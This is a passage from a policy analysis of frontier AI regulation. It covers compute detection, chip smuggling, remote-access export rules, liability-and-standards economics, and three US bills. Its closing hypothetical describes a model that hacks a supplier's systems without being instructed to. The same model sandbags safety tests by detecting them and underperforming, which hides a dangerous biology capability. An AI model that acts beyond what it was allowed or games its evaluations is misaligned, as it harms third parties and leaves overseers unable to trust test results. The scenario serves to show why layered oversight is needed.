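If a developer reports nothing, regulators have no figures to compare and must look for its chips instead. Governments could make cloud companies identify customers that rent more than a set amount of compute, as banks must identify theirs to prevent money laundering. They could also keep a map of large clusters and their owners, based on company announcements and on chip sellers' reports of large sales. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report the location of any cluster faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s. Erben and colleagues suggest keeping more intrusive methods, such as satellite images and energy tracking, as a last resort for developers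 already under suspicion.

A regulator can also investigate when a model scores far higher on tests than its declared compute would predict. But Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency, so an honest developer with good methods can look as if it hid nine-tenths of its training compute. Employees know more about a model's training than can be inferred from its scores, and EU law already protects those who report breaches of the AI Act.

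The most thorough method would have each chip log its own activity for inspectors to read. Erben and colleagues note that the technology isn't available yet, and that using it everywhere would require governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers to work together.

To enforce a cap, a regulator also has to find a training run before it ends, and leading runs last only two to four months. Detection can be slower under a reporting duty, because the regulator can still learn something from a run it discovers a year later.

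### The record of chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and these controls are the best available test of whether governments can decide where chips go. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting cover nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents.

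Trade records and online listings also suggest that restricted chips are reaching China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

Outsiders can estimate a country's total computing power better than they can find individual chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares estimates by two colleagues who didn't share their numbers until both had finished. One added up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented Western cloud capacity, and got the equivalent of 2.7 million H100s. The other estimated how much compute China's AI work requires and got 2.8 million, but warned that both estimates could be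 wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Totals like these could help show whether a country is keeping to a national cap on chips, but they can't be used to check a single training run.

The export controls have still held back most of the supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled ones. Epoch AI's estimates together imply that smuggled chips were perhaps 3% of the world total. How much that share matters depends on how many chips a dangerous run needs. The figures below assume that each H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 90 days.

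| Training run | H100s needed | Share of the median estimate of smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.05% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 0.5% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 5% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 49% |

A training run of 10^27 FLOP would need half of the smuggled chips, which probably belong to many different owners, and gathering that many would be hard to hide. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, would need only about one in 2,000 of them. A low ceiling is therefore much harder to enforce than a high one, and enforcement gets harder every year if governments keep lowering the ceiling to offset better algorithms. After four years the ceiling could fall to 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which four H100s can reach in three months.

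### Megaspeed

Investigations of missing chips can be slow. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, helped move Nvidia's most powerful technology to China. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the Department of Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an inquiry in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Department of Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open 17 months later.

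The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Megaspeed calls its business lawful. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that its former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they are still investigating the company and six other people.

Monitoring detected the activity, and Nvidia cut the company off about a month after the request for records. But the inquiry has lasted several times as long as a training run, so investigations like this one would usually come too late to enforce a cap. Enforcement also depends on the agencies in charge. The Department of Justice points to 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed.

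### Renting chips abroad

A company that can't buy advanced chips may be able to rent them in another country's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to close this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts such a service later also needs a licence, and those that already offered the service have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, unless the customer is an American company and the exporter reports the sale.

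A significant amount means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 counts for about 16,000 units, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but they could match the compute used in DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about four months.

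Applying the rule takes more than counting chips. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, so somebody has to decide which sites belong together. Systems that recommend products on shopping sites or posts on social media are exempt, so a data centre's operator has to know what its customers do with the chips as well as how many they use. The operator also has to find out who ultimately owns each customer. Much of this checking falls to companies that earn money from the customers they check.

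### Who would inspectors have to watch?

Some people who take AI risk seriously see strict control of chips as a danger in itself. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj, a blogger who has advised the American government on chip export controls, argues that whoever controlled the world's compute would have enough power to make an authoritarian society permanent. The post rejects the common comparison with uranium. In large amounts uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor a power station without monitoring the people who use its electricity. AI chips have many kinds of legitimate use, so finding the dangerous ones requires looking at what people do with the chips. After months of searching for a technical way to identify only the dangerous uses and keep the rest private, thedavidsj concluded that there probably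 isn't one. The post still accepts some export controls and customer checks.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that inspectors need to watch only chip factories, the companies that buy AI chips, and data centres. The essay compares this with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, where factories and pharmacies register with the government and submit to inspections. But pharmacies also have to enter each sale to a patient in a database, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

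The essay is more convincing about phones and laptops. Linking many small chips works badly because they have little memory and slow connections. Training one frontier model this way would take an estimated 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest successful training run split across several locations reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. Consumer hardware would start to matter at twice today's level, which it would reach in the mid-2030s at current growth, or sooner if AI sets off an economic boom.

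A lower ceiling would also mean more people for inspectors to watch. At 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could concentrate on a small number of enormous data centres. At 10^24, they would have to track anyone with a few hundred chips, including universities and medium-sized companies. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from any controls, but a cap that falls every year would eventually make that impossible.

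Monitoring only a few sites could still concentrate power, since a government that controls those sites can decide who gets to use advanced AI. Plan A, the proposal the essay defends, would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in a data centre at any time. The plan also includes measures to spread AI among many companies and countries, but the essay concedes that a government could adopt the parts that concentrate power without these measures.

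### What one missed run costs

A tax requires the most precise count of compute. If one good-faith estimate of a run's compute is half as large as another, $500 million of a $1 billion tax bill is in dispute. With a threshold or a cap, the same error matters only for runs near the limit, and a government can allow for it by setting a cap at half the level it considers safe.

A cap needs the most complete detection. Suppose inspectors catch 95% of attempts to train a large model in secret. If one developer tries, it has a 5% chance of getting through. If ten try independently, the chance that at least one gets through is:

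1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

A reporting duty can still be useful if inspectors miss an occasional run. On average they find nine or ten of the ten hidden runs, and the regulator may learn about a missing one when the developer starts selling the model. But if a cap is meant to prevent a single catastrophic run, a 40% chance of missing at least one is close to failure. To reduce that chance to 5%, inspectors would have to catch 99.5% of attempts. If all ten developers exploit the same weakness, the chance that any run escapes detection may be nearer 5%, but if one does, several others are likely to escape too.

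How many developers try to evade the rules depends on what they stand to gain. With a 95% detection rate, a secret run pays off only if success is worth more than 19 times the penalty. A developer that hides a run to avoid reporting it saves only the cost of complying, say $2 million, so California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is enough to deter it. But breaking a cap on compute might give a developer a model worth $100 billion, so the penalty would have to exceed $5 billion. No fine deters a government that trains the model in its own laboratory, so an international cap would depend on inspections and on what other countries are willing to do about violations.

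## Do the instruments work better together?

A government can use several instruments at once, as California does in SB 53, which combines a compute threshold with a revenue test and incident reports. Whether another instrument helps depends on what the existing ones don't cover and whether it would weaken them.

### Four goals

The usual starting point is the economist Jan Tinbergen's argument in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952) that a government with several independent goals generally needs at least as many independent instruments. Suppose each $1 added to the rate of a training tax prevents two dangerous runs a year and raises $100 million for a victims' fund. A government that wants to prevent four runs and raise $500 million needs a rate of $2 for the first goal and $5 for the second. If it can also make developers pay into an insurance pool, it can set the tax at $2 and collect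 the other $300 million from premiums.

Combining instruments helps only if they do different things. A tax per FLOP and a tax per chip-hour affect developers in almost the same way, so using both adds little.

Rules on catastrophic AI risk have at least four goals. To find risky models, a regulator needs information before release, which thresholds and tests can provide. To stop the worst models, it needs the power to ban them. Rewarding care requires a charge that falls when a developer is more careful, and paying victims requires money that is still available after the disaster.

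Liability seems to achieve the last two goals together, but the right amount for each can differ. When victims win only one case in four, the fourfold damages described earlier give the developer the right incentive, but victims who lose $10 billion don't need $40 billion. A law could give the other $30 billion to the state, which would make the payment to victims and the penalty on the developer separate instruments.

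Tinbergen's rule assumes the government knows what each instrument does. The economist William Brainard showed in 1967 that a government unsure of these effects often does better with several instruments, even for a single goal, much as an investor spreads money over several shares. Using several instruments helps less if they tend to fail at the same time.

### A minimum standard plus lawsuits

Steven Shavell, whose four factors for comparing liability and regulation came up earlier, also modelled their joint use in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). In the model, companies know how dangerous they are, but liability alone leads them to take too little care because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. The regulator can't tell which companies are dangerous, so it sets one minimum standard for all of them, which on its own is too strict for the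 safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

Shavell found that combining a standard with liability can work better than using either alone. The standard forces some care from companies that have little to fear from a court, while liability pushes the more dangerous ones to take more care than the standard requires. Since liability prompts this extra care, the standard should be lower than it would be without liability.

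Suppose a developer that spends x million dollars on safety leaves an expected harm of H/x million. The total cost to society is:

total cost = x + H/x

This is lowest when x is the square root of H. But a developer that expects to pay only a share f of the harm spends less:

x = √(f × H)

Suppose one model has H = 100 and another has H = 2,500, so the ideal spending is $10 million for the first and $50 million for the second. One model belongs to a rich developer who expects to pay for 64% of any harm, and the other to a poor developer who expects to pay for 4%.

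| Policy | Total cost if the rich developer has the riskier model | Total cost if the poor developer has the riskier model |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $154.5 million | $280.5 million |
| Best single standard alone | $144.2 million | $144.2 million |
| Liability and the best standard | $122.5 million | $144.2 million |
| Ideal care by both | $120 million | $120 million |

If the rich developer has the riskier model, liability leads it to spend $40 million, but the poor one spends only $2 million. Adding a required minimum of $10 million raises the poor developer's spending without affecting the rich one's. Without liability, the regulator would have to set the minimum at about $36 million, which is too little for the riskier model and too much for the safer one.

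If the poor developer has the riskier model, liability adds no safety, because the best minimum is again $36 million, more than either developer would spend under the threat of a lawsuit. Catastrophes tend to resemble this second case, because even the largest company is poor compared with several trillion dollars of damage.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), by Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson, gives another reason to combine liability and regulation. Under negligence law, a company may not know how much care a court will consider reasonable. It might then take too much care to be on the safe side, or too little if extra care seems unlikely to change the verdict. The paper shows that regulation can correct the errors this uncertainty causes, and that the best regulatory standard is again lower than it would be without liability.

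To see how a low minimum can have a large effect, suppose a developer has three choices:

| Safety spending | Expected harm | Chance that a court finds negligence | Developer's expected cost | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100 million | 40% | $50 million | $110 million |
| $30 million | $75 million | 36% | $57 million | $105 million |
| $50 million | $40 million | 10% | $54 million | $90 million |

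Without a legal minimum, the developer spends $10 million. A minimum of $30 million rules that out, and once the developer has to spend that much, going on to $50 million is cheaper than stopping at $30 million. The regulator gets the best result without having to know what it is, which is an advantage in a field where developers know more than regulators. But a minimum can't help if uncertainty about the courts leads companies to do too much.

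### When one instrument weakens another

A low minimum works in these examples only because developers that meet it can still be liable. If a law made compliance a complete defence in court, the rich developer with the riskier model would cut its spending from $40 million to the required $10 million, and the total cost would rise from $122.5 million to $280 million. The higher figure is nearly twice the cost of a well-chosen standard with no liability. A legislature that wants to offer this defence should set a much stricter standard.

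American courts usually treat compliance with a safety law as evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it, so companies that comply still have most of the incentive that liability gives them to take care. In its assessment of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) sees liability for severe harms as the backstop for the framework's other duties, provided there is "no blanket safe harbor".

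Audits can depend on liability too. Illinois requires frontier developers to hire outside auditors, and the developers pay them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects auditors to compete for clients by being lenient, until only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit discourages developers from hiring one that will approve anything. That threat would disappear if a clean audit also protected the developer in court.

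Regulation can also fix one of liability's weaknesses, which is that developers who fear lawsuits may protect themselves by staying ignorant of dangers. The law can require them to investigate.

Some combinations waste money. In the example with a poor, risky developer, the courts cost money to run and make neither developer more careful, though some victims may still receive compensation. Two agencies that demand the same report in different formats also add little.

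### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, each combining several instruments. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Target | Trigger | Consequence | Liability to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
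| FRONTIER (July text) | Compute, company size and estimated risk | 10^26 FLOP, then revenue and spending, then a finding of imminent risk | Reports, audits, independent verification, temporary suspension | No new rule, but general laws still apply |
| MONITOR | Advanced models | Planned release | Release only with approval | None that Hashim and colleagues describe |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Capabilities, inputs and the model's actions | Planned deployment, inside or outside the company | Government tests and standards, power to block release, bounds on growth | Developer pays for the model's unintended actions against third parties |

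Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced FRONTIER on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, so the details here are those of July. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Heavier duties depend on the company's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

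| Company | Revenue above | AI spending of at least | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $50 million | $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly outside audit, registration |
| Very large | $5 billion | $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company must meet both conditions to reach a tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would therefore have just the basic duties.

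The verifier judges whether the developer's precautions are adequate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines them as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has $50 billion in expected benefits and $40 billion in expected harm, and a $1 billion precaution would halve the harm. The model passes without the precaution, even though it would prevent harm worth 20 times its cost. A developer that expected to pay for the harm would have a reason to take the precaution, so this standard needs to be combined with liability more than most standards do.

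FRONTIER leaves that part to existing law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists civil penalties and a provision preserving generally applicable laws, which would normally include tort law, but no new right for victims to claim damages. A separate statute could fill the gap. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

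To deter verifiers from rubber-stamping models, the July text requires the government to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, prefers licensed specialists to detailed technical standards in the statute because capabilities and best practices keep changing.

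The compute threshold is less adaptable. A Commerce Department official would review it every two years, considering better algorithms among other factors, but could only raise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, which only Congress could do.

FRONTIER would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a fresh finding. Each violation would cost up to $10 million a day. Under the July text, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on these grounds only through such an order. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock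 criticises that decision for lacking any due process. FRONTIER would give developers a hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order, but the government would lose its improvised use of export controls, which had worked within a day.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Under that approach, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, the White House decides on releases through executive orders and export controls.

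The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, including the company's own staff. This would cover the months of internal use that a rule applying only at release misses. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" that states may exceed (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The revised FRONTIER and MONITOR would also leave stronger state laws in place. A September draft in the Senate would instead have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also have combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models.

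SAFE's emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will be eight times as large by then.

All three bills depend on evaluators who can keep up with new models. Third Way considers the $15 million budget of CAISI, the federal AI testing center, too small for systematic assessment. If 15 models a year needed a full review, the whole budget would provide $1 million for each. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a review deadline makes the problem worse if developers may release a model when the evaluator misses it. It also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

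### Capabilities or inputs?

One clause of the SAFE draft leaves open whether to limit capabilities or inputs. It would let CAISI make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development.

Suppose CAISI limits an input by letting a company's training compute no more than double each year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the company's models improve as much as they would from a sixfold increase in compute alone. If algorithms improve 20-fold, the equivalent increase is 40-fold. To hold the combined gain to fourfold a year, CAISI would have to let compute grow by only a third in the first case and cut it by 80% in the second. Both rates of algorithmic progress are within the range of current estimates.

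A bound on capabilities avoids this calculation, but nobody knows whether a model exceeds the bound until the model exists. The developer can then agree not to use the model, but somebody could still steal it. The measure of capability also has to rise gradually. On AISI's hardest cyber range, the number of completed attacks jumped, and a limit on its yearly growth would have given no warning.

CAISI could use the two together by setting a target for capability and limiting compute to meet it. Suppose it wants a year's gains to equal those from a fourfold increase in compute and expects algorithms to improve threefold, so it lets compute grow by a third. Tests then show a tenfold gain, so algorithms improved 7.5-fold. If CAISI expects the same algorithmic improvement next year, it has to cut compute by almost half to hold the gain to fourfold, and by more to make up for the overshoot.

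Who chooses the limit also matters, because a company would tend to pick the one that restricted it least. A developer that expects to find much better algorithms would prefer a limit on compute, while one planning a huge training run with familiar methods might prefer a limit on capabilities.

"Inputs" could also cover more than training compute. A company that can't train a larger model may run thousands of AI agents to search for better algorithms, and CAISI could limit the compute those agents use. The draft separately lets CAISI require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

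### One model, four steps

A hypothetical company with $5 billion in assets plans to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The law combines a trigger at 10^26 FLOP, government tests, a release decision and liability.

The company has to notify the regulator before training starts, so that testers can prepare, and it has to protect the model from theft. The compute threshold that triggers these duties ensures that large models are examined, but it doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

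In the tests, the model completes an attack on a simulated network in eight of ten attempts but does badly on biology. The regulator allows the company to offer the model to customers, but requires it to monitor for hacking and forbids it to publish the weights. Without the regulator, the company might have published them.

Three months later, a customer uses the model to manage deliveries. Without being told to, it breaks into a supplier's computers to change a schedule and does $300 million of damage. The tests hadn't covered this behavior. Investigators trace the intrusion, and the company pays and corrects the fault. SAFE's liability rule seems designed for cases like this. Whether it would also cover a criminal who uses the model to attack someone depends on whose intentions count.

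The model was also much better at biology than its scores suggested, because it detected the tests and underperformed on them. A year later, a small group uses it to design a virus that kills millions of people. The trigger had worked, but the release decision relied on tests that missed the model's ability. Investigators can't tell from the virus which model helped, and even if they could, $5 billion would pay for very little of the harm.

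Other failures stop at different points:

| Failure | Compute trigger | Tests | Release decision | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model with an obvious hacking ability | Flags it | Find it | Can stop it | Rarely needed |
| Similar model distilled with 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Misses it | Not required | Not required | Works if the developer can pay |
| Harmful behavior that appears only in real use | Flags the model | Miss it | Lets it through | Works after a smaller accident |
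| Dangerous model from a company with few assets | Flags it | Find it | Can stop it | Too weak |
| Hidden ability that leads to an untraceable catastrophe | Flags the model | Miss it | Lets it through | Fails |

The first three steps stop a dangerous model only if all of them work. Suppose the trigger covers 90% of dangerous models, the tests find 80% of those, and the regulator acts correctly on 90% of the findings. Together they stop 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of dangerous models. Adding another step that a model must fail before the regulator can act would lower that figure.

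Liability doesn't depend on the trigger or the tests, since it can also affect developers whose models they missed. If it led developers to fix half of the dangers that would otherwise be missed, the share of dangerous models that get through would fall from 35% to about 18%. For catastrophes that can't be traced to a developer, the share would stay close to 35%. A regulator can add other safeguards that don't depend on the compute trigger by testing a random sample of smaller models, or by allowing emergency orders against a model of any size. FRONTIER's emergency power covers only developers above the compute threshold.

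Neither change would reveal the hidden biological ability. Controls outside AI, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, might stop the group from making the virus. A compute cap below 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have blocked this model even if no one detected the ability, but it would also have blocked every harmless model trained with that much compute.
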